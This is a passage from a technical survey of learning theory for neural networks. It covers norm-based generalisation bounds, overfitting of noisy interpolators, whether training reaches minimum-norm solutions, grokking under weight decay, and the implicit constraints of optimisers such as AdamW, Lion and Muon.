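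**Norm-constrained ERM.** For a feedforward network, projecting the rows of any solution's W onto the span of the training inputs leaves the training loss unchanged and does not increase the norm. The result is therefore another solution, and the lower bound applies to it. So for every radius, some output fails when n is well below Nd. For recurrent networks on the general version, every output is bad if the ball is too small to contain a good predictor. A larger ball also contains the low-norm interpolant, so ERM can return it. The transformer theorem, by contrast, covers every output for a suitable radius.

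**Min-norm ε-ERM.** The comparison argument for this rule applies with the transformer from the proof as the comparison network. That transformer does not depend on the sample, apart from logarithmic factors in its weights. Its training loss is at most 2e, so with ε = 2e the rule's output has training loss at most 4e. The same reasoning works for recurrent networks on the simple version if the architecture keeps the update independent of the state, as the proof's construction does.

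**Regularised stationary points.** As with other networks, no upper bound can hold for every stationary point of a transformer, because the origin is one of them. An upper bound does hold for global minimisers of the penalised loss. Let θ* be the network from the proof and set λ = 4e/‖θ*‖². Comparing the global minimiser's penalised loss with that of θ* shows that the minimiser has a training loss of at most 4e and a squared norm of at most 2‖θ*‖², so it lies in a ball to which the uniform bound applies.

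| Architecture and task | Norm-constrained ERM | Min-norm ε-ERM | Stationary points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, general | all outputs succeed for a suitable radius | all succeed for a suitable ε | global minimisers succeed for a suitable λ; the origin fails |
| Recurrent, simple | all succeed, with the extra constraint | all succeed if updates ignore the state | global minimisers succeed under the same condition; the origin fails |
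| Recurrent, general, n ≤ N^c₁, one label per sequence | some output fails for every radius | all fail for every ε | all global minimisers fail; other points are open |
| Feedforward, simple, n well below Nd | some output fails for every radius | all fail for every ε | all fail for every λ |

The transformer therefore keeps its advantage in growth rate under both ERM rules and among global minimisers of the penalised loss. Under norm-constrained ERM the advantage is weaker, because the lower bounds concern only the worst output. For regularised stationary points in general, the theory shows that feedforward networks fail but does not show that training a transformer avoids its bad stationary points.

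The conclusion depends more on the size of the bounds than on the difference in rules. With 78 or more coordinates per token, the transformer's formula for a risk of 0.1 falls below the feedforward span bound only at lengths of about 220,000 tokens, if the formula's unspecified constant is 1. The rotation bound, which applies to SGD but not to AdamW, is already 7.2 million samples at N = 1,000, compared with about 620,000 for the formula.

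## Norm bounds when noisy data are fitted exactly

Suppose the labels are y = f*(x) + noise, where the noise has variance σ² and does not depend on x. Even the true function f* then has population risk σ²/2. A network that interpolates the noisy sample has zero training loss, so its generalisation gap is at least σ²/2 however well it predicts. To show that such a network predicts nearly as well as f*, a uniform bound on the gap must be almost exactly σ²/2, and a bound twice as large is not enough. Researchers dispute whether any bound over a norm ball can achieve this.

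The norm of an interpolating network must also grow with n. If the labels are random signs, every function has population risk at least ½, so a network that fits them all has a gap of at least ½. For two-layer ReLU networks with clipped outputs, the gap over the ball of radius B is at most about 4B²r/√n. This bound must be at least ½ for any ball that contains such a network, so the network's squared norm must be at least about √n/(8r), or 125 for a million inputs of length 1.

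### Norms that grow with the sample

Norms can grow with n even when the labels are clean. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST. They used SGD with batch size 1 and stopped when the output for the correct class exceeded every other output by at least 10 on 99% of the sample.

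The weights' distance from their starting point grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew in proportion to n. Two published norm-based bounds therefore grew like n^0.68, while the test error fell like n^(−0.43). With 16 times as much data, the bounds rise by a factor of 6.6 and the test error falls to 30% of its earlier value. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

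Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the problem to uniform convergence itself, and they construct a linear classifier to prove that it can fail. Each input has a short signal part x₁ = 2y·u, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The rest of the input, x₂, consists of D independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 32/D, which have nothing to do with the label. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step gives

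w₁ = 2n·u and w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢx₂⁽ⁱ⁾.

With n = 1,000 and D = 10 million, the signal part contributes 4y to the output on any input. On a fresh input, the noise part contributes a random number with standard deviation 0.32, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise part contributes about 32y because w₂ contains that input's own noise vector, which brings the output to about 36y.

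Suppose we reverse the sign of x₂ in every training example and keep the labels. The output on these examples is about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets all of them wrong, even though the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original.

A two-sided uniform bound must limit |R − L̂| for every classifier that the algorithm typically returns, on every typical sample. If we discard a quarter of all samples as atypical, at least half of all samples still remain together with their reversed versions. Some classifier with almost no population error therefore misclassifies every point in one of the remaining samples. This makes the bound close to 1, even though every classifier in the class predicts well.

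The norm gives a more familiar explanation of the same failure. ‖w‖² is about 36n, the margin is 36 and the input length r is about 5.7, so ‖w‖r/(margin·√n) is about 0.94 for every n, and more data does not improve the bound.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes were spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The trained network misclassified all of these points, although its test error fell like n^(−0.5).

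Their theorem concerns bounds on |R − L̂| and does not exclude a one-sided bound on R − L̂. They also note that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) extends the argument to classifiers with the largest possible margin γ. For a linear problem with many more dimensions than samples, any valid bound of the form G/γᵖ, where p is a whole number, exceeds an absolute constant at the max-margin solution with probability close to ½. The margin bound that Wei and colleagues use for regularised networks has this form with p = 1.

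### A linear example in which fitting noise does no harm

Suppose there are n = 1,000 training examples, and each input has d = 1,000,000 Gaussian coordinates with variance 1/d, so that E‖x‖² = 1. The labels are pure noise with variance 1, so the best predictor is zero, with risk ½.

The inputs have length about 1 and are almost perpendicular, with inner products of about 0.001. The minimum-norm interpolator is therefore close to ŵ = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, since ŵ·xⱼ is approximately yⱼ. Its squared norm is about Σᵢ yᵢ² ≈ 1,000. On a fresh input its output has variance of only 1,000/d = 0.001, so the fitted noise barely affects new predictions and the population risk is 0.5005.

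Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, study this setting with a few additional strong coordinates that carry the signal. They confirm that ordinary uniform convergence fails. In the pure-noise example, changing the sign of every input gives an equally likely sample, for which the rule returns −ŵ. On the original sample −ŵ predicts −yᵢ, so its training loss is ½·2² = 2, while its population risk is still about ½. A two-sided bound on the difference between training loss and population risk must therefore be at least about 1.5, three times the difference for ŵ.

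The worst-case gap between training loss and population risk is larger over the whole norm ball. If we add one strong coordinate with variance 1, a predictor in the ball can put its entire squared norm of 1,000 on it. The average square of this coordinate over 1,000 samples typically differs from 1 by about 0.045, so the training loss and population risk differ by about ½ × 1,000 × 0.045 ≈ 22, and this gap grows like √n.

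### Restricting the bound to interpolators

The predictors that make the bound fail in these examples do not fit the sample. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider only predictors with norm at most B and zero training loss. This condition makes the class depend on the sample, but learning theory has long used it for noise-free problems. In 2020 they conjectured that every such predictor has risk of at most about B²·E‖x‖²/(2n).

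In the example, this bound is 1,000 × 1/2,000 = ½, which equals the unavoidable risk. An earlier result by Srebro and colleagues implies a bound of the same form but with an additional factor of 200,000 log³n, which is about 66 million for n = 1,000.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved the conjecture for Gaussian inputs, with a correction that vanishes as n grows. They use a comparison theorem by Gordon that replaces the random matrix of inputs with random vectors. For pure noise, a predictor w can interpolate in the simplified problem only if

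√(2n·R(w)) ≤ h·w,

up to small corrections, where h is a Gaussian vector with the same covariance as the inputs. Since h·w ≤ B‖h‖ and ‖h‖² is close to E‖x‖², squaring both sides gives the bound.

The bound also remains accurate when fitting noise harms generalisation. In the table, the number of weak features varies, while n stays fixed at 1,000 and total energy at 1. The values come from large-sample formulas for the minimum-norm interpolator.

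| Features d | Squared norm | Bound | Actual population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 11,000 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 0.5005 | 0.5005 |

An interpolator whose norm is α times the minimum can have α² times the unavoidable risk of 0.5. When the strong coordinate is present, an interpolator can give it a weight v and use the weak features to cancel its effect on all 1,000 samples, which adds about 1,000v² to the squared norm. An interpolator with twice the minimum norm can therefore have v² = 3 and a risk of ½(1 + 3) = 2. With 1.1 times the minimum norm, the worst risk is 0.605, so an optimiser that slightly misses the minimum-norm solution increases the risk only a little.

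Koehler and colleagues show that, for a non-zero target w*, the minimum-norm interpolator approaches the optimal risk under three conditions. The number of strong input directions must be small relative to n, the total energy of the other directions must be small relative to n/‖w*‖², and this energy must be spread over many more than n directions. Bartlett and colleagues had found similar conditions in 2020 without using uniform convergence. The new proof shows that the low risk comes from the small norm, and it covers every low-norm interpolator.

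Both results rely on Gaussian inputs. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that non-Gaussian inputs can behave very differently, even for the well-studied interpolators that minimise the sum of absolute weights.

Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Optimistic Rates*, extend the bound to predictors that fit the sample only partly:

√R(w) ≤ √L̂(w) + ‖w‖·√(E‖x‖²/(2n)),

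again up to small corrections. In the pure-noise example, shrink ŵ by a factor t between 0 and 1. The training loss is then ½(1 − t)² and the norm is t√1,000, so the right side is (1 − t)√½ + t√½ = √½ for every t. The bound on the risk is ½ whether the predictor fits all of the noise, half of it or none.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning rules by what happens to their expected risk as n grows. Overfitting is benign if the risk approaches the lowest possible value R*, tempered if it approaches a finite value above R*, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or, in classification, approaches the error of random guessing. In the linear example, overfitting is benign if d grows much faster than n, and tempered if d = 2n.

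In practice the input distribution stays fixed as one collects more data. Mallinar and colleagues trained a large image network to interpolation on CIFAR-10 with some labels flipped. Its behaviour was tempered: test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above the optimum as n increased. On a two-class version of MNIST, a fully connected network was also tempered when trained to interpolation, but benign when they stopped training after one pass through the data.

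*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) points out that benign and tempered interpolators memorise the same amount of label noise and differ only in how much of it affects predictions on new inputs.

### ReLU networks with one input

A wide ReLU network can interpolate many noisy samples in a fixed dimension, which a linear predictor can't do. In *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Joshi, Vardi and Srebro analyse the smallest-norm two-layer network that fits n noisy labels at random points between 0 and 1. As in the uniqueness result of Boursier and Flammarion, the norm includes the biases but not the network's linear term.

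Joining neighbouring points with straight lines would be fairly harmless, because each prediction would lie between two noisy labels. But penalising biases favours fewer kinks. Suppose that four neighbouring points have labels 0, 1, 1, 0, that the gaps between them are ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃, and that the straight-line interpolant bends the other way at the two outer points. The minimum-norm network then extends the two outer lines until they meet above the middle gap, using one kink instead of two. The resulting spike has height

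1 + ℓ₂/(ℓ₁ + ℓ₃).

With ℓ₂ ten times as long as each of the outer gaps, the spike reaches 6, although no label exceeds 1.

The harm depends on how often ℓ₁ and ℓ₃ are both tiny. Gaps between random points behave like independent exponential variables with mean 1/n, so s = n(ℓ₁ + ℓ₃) has density s·e^(−s). With the loss |f − y|ᵖ, the average contribution of a spike is proportional to

∫ s^(−p)·s·e^(−s) ds,

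which is finite for p < 2 and infinite for p = 2. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with probability approaching 1, the risk under absolute loss is at most a constant multiple of the noise level. Under squared loss, it exceeds every fixed bound as n grows. The same network is therefore tempered under one loss and catastrophic under the other. The integral diverges only logarithmically at p = 2, which suggests that the squared-loss risk grows slowly.

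The average over training sets is infinite even under absolute loss, because the network extends its outermost lines to the ends of the interval, and these lines are extremely steep if the last two points are close together. With equally spaced points, the spike in the example has height 1.5, and overfitting is tempered for every p ≥ 1. Catastrophic overfitting therefore requires both noisy labels and irregular spacing.

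A norm-based bound does not explain even the moderate cases. For 1,000 equally spaced points with random ±1 labels, the slope of the straight-line interpolant changes by 2n on average at each point, about two million in total. Every interpolating network then has a squared norm of at least about four million, so the complexity bound B²r/√n exceeds 100,000. In the high-dimensional linear example, two ReLU units can express ŵ with a squared norm of 4√n ≈ 126, so the same bound stays at about 4 as n grows. Joshi and colleagues instead use the geometry of neighbouring points to prove their upper bound.

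### More than one input dimension

Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, study classification, where the height of a spike matters less because only the sign of the output counts. The correct label is always +1, but each training label is −1 with probability p < ½. They consider networks satisfying the first-order optimality (KKT) conditions for minimising ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 on every training example. Once gradient descent with tiny steps on the logistic loss classifies every example according to its training label, the direction of the parameter vector converges to that of such a network.

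With one input and large n, every such network has an error rate on clean labels between order p⁵ and order √p. At p = 0.1, p⁵ is 0.00001 and √p is 0.32. The lower bound comes from runs of five neighbouring points with flipped labels, since the output must be negative somewhere between them. For local minima of the constrained problem, the error rate is provably proportional to p.

With inputs on a sphere whose dimension grows polynomially with n, overfitting is benign. For networks with nearly the largest margin, the clean error falls exponentially with the dimension. This result relies on bias terms, and networks without them can overfit catastrophically. In experiments, overfitting changed gradually from tempered to benign as the dimension increased.

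In fixed dimension, minimising a norm can prevent benign overfitting. An interpolator that approaches f* has to fit each noisy label with a spike much narrower than the distance between samples. Norms that measure smoothness are large for such spikes, so the minimum-norm interpolator spreads each error over a wider region.

*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) proves this for Sobolev norms, which measure the size of a function's derivatives up to order k through integrals of their p-th powers. The result assumes that k lies between d/p and 1.5d/p, where d is the input dimension. The proof places a bump on every sample to bound the minimum norm. An interpolator whose norm is close to this minimum must then stay near the wrong label in a region around many of the noisy points.

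Every interpolator within a factor γ of the minimum norm has excess risk at least C·γ^(−pd/(kp − d)) for large n, where C > 0 does not depend on n. For d = 3, p = 2 and k = 2, the exponent is −6, so doubling γ divides the lower bound by 64.

The theorem does not cover ReLU networks directly. Even for one-dimensional inputs, the associated seminorm ∫|f″| corresponds to k = 2 and p = 1, while the theorem requires k < 1.5. However, *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) points to growing evidence that ReLU networks do not overfit benignly on noisy data.

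Without noise, minimum-norm interpolation works much better. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (2026) derives sharp error estimates for two-layer networks that interpolate a target of finite norm at increasingly dense points.

Fitting noisy data exactly can also do only moderate harm even when the network's norm is not small. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves this tempered behaviour for networks of on/off units with binary weights. *Deep lifts* (2026) finds a lower bound on the risk, proportional to the share of corrupted labels, for another class of interpolating networks.

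### Setting B, ε and λ when labels are noisy

**Norm-constrained ERM** still has a guarantee if B stays fixed and the ball contains a good network, because τ still shrinks with n. The guarantee fails once B is large enough for interpolation, unless the problem has a special structure. *Optimistic Rates* proves that, under the conditions for benign overfitting in Gaussian linear regression, every radius B ≥ ‖w*‖ gives nearly optimal risk. The theorem assumes that ERM picks the minimiser with the smallest norm when there are several, since a ball with twice the minimum interpolating norm also contains an interpolator with four times the unavoidable risk.

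The norm of the network returned by **min-norm ε-ERM** depends on how ε compares with the noise. If the network can interpolate the data and ε is below σ²/2, the returned network has a generalisation gap of at least σ²/2 − ε. For two-layer ReLU networks with clipped outputs, its squared norm must then be at least about (σ²/2 − ε)√n/(4r), which grows with n. If ε is slightly above σ²/2, a network that expresses f* qualifies for the comparison argument, so the norm stays bounded. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 and n = 1,000, the training loss of f* averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.022, so ε = 0.55 is usually enough.

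In linear regression, interpolation needs the weak energy to be spread over many more than n directions to reach nearly optimal risk. Zhou and colleagues show that a training loss equal to that of w* gives nearly optimal risk without this condition. Statisticians call this choice of ε the discrepancy principle, and applying it requires knowing or estimating σ². *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* (2026) studies a variant for neural networks.

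**Regularised stationary points** keep their norm bound k·avg(y²)/(4λ), because noise only adds about σ² to avg(y²). Whether fitting noise lowers the penalised loss depends on λ. For a two-layer network that expresses f*, the errors on the sample are pure noise. If they are random signs, the largest average product of these errors and the output of a unit-length ReLU unit is at most about 2r/√n. When λ is above this value, adding a small unit that fits only noise raises the penalised loss. The λ = 16r/√n from structural risk minimisation is eight times as large, so it meets this condition without an estimate of σ².

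As λ falls towards zero at a fixed n, global minimisers approach minimum-norm interpolants and develop the same problems. The origin remains a stationary point, but the result of Kornowski and colleagues for one-dimensional inputs excludes it, because the constraints in that result require the network's output to match the sign of every training label.

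## Whether training reaches the solutions the theorems assume

Theorems about the two ERM rules apply to a trained network only if training comes close to a global minimum, but gradient descent with weight decay may instead converge to a poor stationary point. The outcome depends on the data, width, initial weights, training time and optimiser.

### Datasets on which the problem is hard

With labels ±1 and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y f(x)), min-norm ε-ERM with ε = 0 means finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin y f(x) of at least 1. *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training* (Wang and Pilanci, 2023) proves that this is NP-hard for two-layer ReLU networks, even approximately. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can bring the squared norm within √(84/83) − 1, or about 0.6%, of the minimum on every dataset. The same holds for minimising the hinge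 loss plus a weight penalty. Allowing more than n + 1 units does not remove the difficulty, but the theorem does not cover the squared loss.

The hard step is finding the best direction u for a new unit, as in the optimality certificate P. In the hard instances every label is +1, and the task is to maximise Σᵢ cᵢ[u·xᵢ]₊ over unit vectors u, for given non-negative numbers cᵢ. The maximum equals the length of the longest vector obtainable by summing a subset of the vectors cᵢxᵢ. The n samples have 2ⁿ subsets, and choosing the best one is a form of Max-Cut, an NP-hard problem about splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups.

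The problem is easier on some datasets. If inputs with the same label have non-negative inner products and inputs with different labels have non-positive ones, the problem splits into two convex problems, and two units are enough. If only the second condition holds, a randomised polynomial-time algorithm finds a solution within about 25% of the minimum. The hardness result only rules out a guarantee for all data, so gradient descent could still succeed on typical data.

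### How wide a network must be

Another question is how often the penalised loss has bad local minima. In a two-layer ReLU network, a unit's activation pattern is the set of training inputs on which it is active, together with the sign of its output weight. Fixing the pattern of every unit defines a region of weight space. Within that region, the network's outputs on the sample are linear in the products aw, and the smallest penalty for given products is λΣ‖aw‖, which is convex. Every local minimum in the region therefore attains the region's lowest penalised loss, and it is bad only if the region contains no global minimiser.

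Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues count the regions that do contain one. Some global minimiser has at most n + 1 non-zero units, so a region contains it if the region's m patterns include the ones that those units use. The other units can have zero weights. Choosing a region at random amounts to drawing m patterns independently from a list of C possible ones. This is the coupon-collector problem, which asks how many random coupons one must draw to obtain all the coupons one needs. A single draw misses a given pattern with probability 1 − 1/C, so m draws miss at least one of the n + 1 required patterns with probability at most

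(n + 1)·e^(−m/C).

This is below δ once m ≥ C·log((n + 1)/δ). In d input dimensions, C is at most of order min(nᵈ, 2ⁿ). For 16 samples in four dimensions, C is 2,304, and about 13,400 units are enough for 95% of the regions to contain a global minimiser and no bad local minimum. For 1,000 samples in ten dimensions, C is about 10²².

Without the penalty, the corresponding width is only of order n/d, or 100 in the last example. At that width the network has about as many weights as labels, and any set of units that can fit the labels is enough, whereas with the penalty the network needs the particular patterns that fit them with the smallest penalty. The unpenalised result shows only that few regions contain bad stationary points, not that most contain a global minimiser.

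The large width is necessary for some data. Suppose the training inputs have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and p of them have label 1. A single unit can fit these p labels with |a|‖w‖ = √p, whereas separate units need a total of p. The smallest-norm network therefore needs one unit that is active on all p inputs, and a random unit is active on all of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵖ. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues show that the set of inputs on which a unit is active never changes during training on such data. If λ is not too large and the initial directions are random, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on a network with m units misses the global minimum with probability at least 1 − m·2⁻ᵖ. For p = 50, even a network with a million units reaches the global minimum with probability below one in a billion.

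They also measured how often a region contains a global minimiser when the inputs are Gaussian, the labels come from a ReLU network of width ten, and λ = 0.01. For 4, 8 or 16 samples in 2, 4 or 8 dimensions, they drew 100 random regions on each of five datasets and solved the convex problem in each region. The share of regions with a global minimiser approached 1 once the width exceeded C, and few regions had one at smaller widths. Bad local minima occurred in about a tenth of the regions at some widths below C, and almost never above it. In regions with neither a global minimiser nor a bad local minimum, the best point was not stationary, so training can leave the region and continue downhill. But for perpendicular inputs, almost all regions had bad local minima at small widths. Gradient descent may therefore do better on ordinary data at widths below C than the theorem guarantees, although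 the experiments cover at most 16 samples.

Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues do not settle how far the norm exceeds the minimum when training does not reach it. If the excess is small, the upper bounds for min-norm ε-ERM still hold almost unchanged, because they use only an upper limit on the norm.

### Small initial weights

A count of regions is informative only if training ends in a more or less random region. Training from small weights does not, because the units turn towards a few directions before they grow. This early turning makes gradient flow miss the global minimum at any width above one on the data that Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues construct.

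The d training inputs lie close to d fixed unit vectors, and the label of x is v·x for a unit vector v. The labels are all positive, so the single unit [v·x]₊ fits them exactly. While the weights are still tiny, each unit either turns towards one common direction or becomes inactive on the whole sample. The active units then grow together and act as a single unit, whose direction approaches v. Finally, the inactive units shrink to zero. With m units, the training error ends close to zero with probability at least 1 − (3/4)ᵐ, which is 99.7% for m = 20, but the norm is not the smallest possible. Two units with different directions would achieve a lower penalised loss.

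The theorem requires the initial scale α to be below an unspecified threshold and λ to be at most an input-dependent constant times a small power of α. Gradient flow converges to the limit even though it is usually a saddle point, where using an inactive unit could lower the norm without changing the fit.

An optimiser can miss the smallest norm and still return a network that predicts well. If the true function is [v·x]₊, the returned network is almost equal to it, while the network with the smaller norm fits the sample but computes a different function. Proofs that min-norm ε-ERM fails rely on such low-norm interpolants, so their lower bounds need not apply to an optimiser that does not find them.

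### Norm reduction after the data are fitted

Finding weights with low training loss is easier than finding the smallest-norm weights that achieve it. Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent with weight decay lowers the penalised loss at every step until the weight norm falls below a threshold. The factor by which the loss falls depends on the current weights, so the theorem gives no fixed rate. It also doesn't establish which network gradient descent approaches among the many with near-zero training loss.

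For small λ, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, describe the whole path. They study the gradient flow

dθ/dt = −∇L̂(θ) − λθ.

Over any fixed period of time, the penalty's effect vanishes as λ → 0, so the weights follow the unpenalised flow to a set of points where ∇L̂ = 0. For a wide network, this is typically the set of weights with zero training loss. The penalty starts to matter at times of order 1/λ. If the weights move off the set, the loss gradient pushes them back, so only the component of −λθ along the set has a lasting effect. The weights therefore move along the set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest.

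The theorem assumes that the training loss is smooth, which excludes ReLU networks. It also assumes that the unpenalised flow stays bounded, which excludes classifiers that separate the training data when trained with the logistic loss. Near the limit of that flow, the local minima must form a smooth surface, and the loss must rise in every direction off the surface with curvature bounded away from zero.

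An example from Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, shows both phases. The model is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the only training sample is x = (1, 1) with label 2, and training starts at w = (−1, 1). For the gradient flow above, the sum s = w₁ + w₂ and the difference q = w₁ − w₂ evolve separately:

ds/dt = −2(s − 2) − λs and dq/dt = −λq.

The sum reaches its final value within a few units of time, but the difference takes a time of order 1/λ to vanish. In the table, λ = 0.01, the true function is x₁ + x₂, and the inputs are independent standard normals.

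| Time | Training loss | Squared norm | Population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 3.85 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 2.25 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 0.00005 | 1.98 | 0.0025 |

By time 3 the model has fitted the sample with weights close to (0, 2), but it predicts poorly. The weights then move along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to (1, 1), the interpolating solution with the smallest norm.

This pattern, in which the training loss is low long before the test error falls, is called grokking. Power and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for a small transformer that learned modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir point to networks that start with large weights, which at first behave like their neural tangent kernels and fit the sample with nearly random features. The norm then falls slowly, which changes the features.

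Musat reaches a similar conclusion for smooth networks with at least as many weights as label values. The penalised loss never increases under gradient flow, so a network that starts with zero training loss has L̂(θ) ≤ (λ/2)‖θ(0)‖² from then on. For small λ, the network therefore stays close to the zero-loss set. Musat proves that near this set the gradient of the training loss is almost perpendicular to it, so only weight decay moves the network along the set. He also trained small two-layer ReLU networks on modular addition and compared each update with the predicted direction of fastest norm reduction. The two agreed most closely while the test loss was falling.

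Neither theorem shows that the drift improves predictions. If the true function in the example were 2x₂, the population risk would be near 0 at the end of the first phase, and the drift to (1, 1) would raise it to 1. The argument for generalisation also requires a target of low representation cost, as the upper bounds for min-norm ε-ERM do. Wang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for delayed generalisation, which is that the network is approximately homogeneous near the path and stays long enough in a region where the gradient of the training loss and the penalised loss are both small.

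The role of weight decay also depends on the task. Grokking can occur in classification without any penalty, though usually later and less abruptly. In regression, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir know of no way for it to occur without weight decay.

For min-norm ε-ERM, this work supports a local version of the rule with ε close to zero. The drift ends where no small movement along the zero-loss set reduces the norm, and that point need not have the smallest norm overall. The drift can also be very slow. For the network f(x) = a·w·x with x = y = 1, the difference a² − w² shrinks exactly as e^(−2λt). If training starts at a = 10 and w = 0.1, the squared norm falls from 100 to 2.1 after a time of about 2.5/λ, which is about 250,000 steps with λ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.01. A run that stops earlier returns a network that fits the sample but has a larger norm.

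### Global convergence with added noise

Random noise can free training from bad stationary points. In mean-field Langevin dynamics, one describes a very wide two-layer network by a probability distribution ν over the weights (a, w) of its units. The output is the average of a·σ(w·x) over ν, where σ is the activation function. It is linear in ν, so the training loss is a convex function of ν, although it is not convex in the individual weights. Each step updates every unit by

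(a, w) ← (a, w) − η∇V(a, w) + √(2Tη)·G, with V(a, w) = −a·avg((y − f(x))σ(w·x)),

where G is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers and T, the temperature, sets the strength of the noise.

In the limit of infinitely many units and infinitely small steps, this procedure lowers L̂(ν) + T∫ν log ν. The second term is T times the negative entropy of ν, which is smallest when the units are spread out evenly. The sum is strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimiser, with density proportional to e^(−V/T). *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) proves that the dynamics converge to this minimiser when the weights stay in a bounded set and are initially uniform. Earlier results from 2021 and 2022 cover unbounded weights.

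They also show that the limit predicts well on some problems. One example has Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on a single unknown direction through a function the model can represent. If the inner weights lie on a sphere and the temperature is low, the excess risk is of order d/n up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate. For d = 1,000 and a million samples, d/n is 0.001. The bound of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues for SGD with weight decay contains √(d/n), which is 0.032 here, but it does not require the model to represent the target exactly.

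The convergence guarantee requires the gradient over the whole training set at every step and applies to a continuous distribution of units. The entropy term replaces the weight penalty, so the limit is not the output of any of the three selection rules. Lowering T reduces the influence of the entropy but slows the dynamics. The time a unit needs to cross a barrier of height h in V typically grows like e^(h/T), so for h = 1, lowering T from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies this time by about 22,000.

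### The norms that common optimisers limit

All these results assume that weight decay acts as the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², which is true for plain gradient descent. Many large models instead train with optimisers whose update has a limited size however large the gradient is. Write such a step as

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηΔ, with N(Δ) ≤ 1,

for some norm N. By the triangle inequality, N(θ) − 1/λ shrinks by at least the factor (1 − ηλ) at each step while it is positive, and once N(θ) is at most 1/λ it stays so. The decay strength λ therefore sets a maximum size for the weights.

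*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) analyses the case in which Δ is the direction, among those with N(Δ) ≤ 1, that lowers the loss fastest when subtracted from the weights. Inside the ball N(θ) ≤ 1/λ, each step is then a step of the Frank–Wolfe method, a classical algorithm for constrained optimisation. If the weights converge and the step sizes have an infinite sum, the limit satisfies the KKT conditions for minimising L̂(θ) subject to N(θ) ≤ 1/λ, but it need not be a global minimiser. If N is the Euclidean norm, Δ is the gradient divided by its length, and the constrained problem is norm-constrained ERM with B = 1/λ.

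Popular optimisers correspond to other norms. AdamW behaves roughly like a method that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. Lion uses the signs of an average of past gradients. For each weight matrix, Muon replaces all the non-zero singular values of the averaged gradient with 1. The table shows how large a single matrix may become under each constraint.

| Optimiser | Quantity limited to 1/λ | Largest Frobenius norm of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix at λ = 0.1 |
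|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with steps of fixed length | Euclidean norm of all weights | 10 |
| Muon | spectral norm of each matrix | 316 |
| Lion, approximately AdamW | absolute value of each weight | 10,000 |

The width-free bounds for norm-constrained ERM need a limit on the Frobenius norm that does not grow with the width, which the constraints of Muon, Lion and AdamW do not provide. These constraints can also select a different function than a Frobenius-norm constraint would. For example, when f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is fitted to the single sample x = (2, 1) with label 5, the interpolating weights with the smallest Euclidean norm are (2, 1), and those with the smallest maximum absolute value are (5/3, 5/3). On the input (0, 1), the first weights give a prediction of 1 and the second about 1.67.

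**AdamW.** The theorem of Xie and Li assumes gradients over the full training set, a continuously differentiable loss, a step size that never increases and has an infinite sum, and momentum constants β₁ ≤ β₂ < 1, which control how long Adam averages past gradients and squared gradients. It does not prove that the weights converge. Xie and Li also trained a two-layer transformer on a small language dataset. The largest weight stayed near or below 1/λ when β₁ = β₂ or when ηλ was much smaller than 1 − β₂, but not with the default constants 0.9 and 0.999. They do not expect weights to reach the limit when the gradient noise is large.

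**Lion.** In *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, Chen, Liu and colleagues connect Lion to the constraint that every weight is at most 1/λ in absolute value. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) reports a later result that Lion approaches KKT points of this constrained problem at a rate of √p·K^(−1/4) after K steps, where p is the number of weights. *Lions and Muons* treats Lion and Muon as versions of Frank–Wolfe with stochastic gradients.

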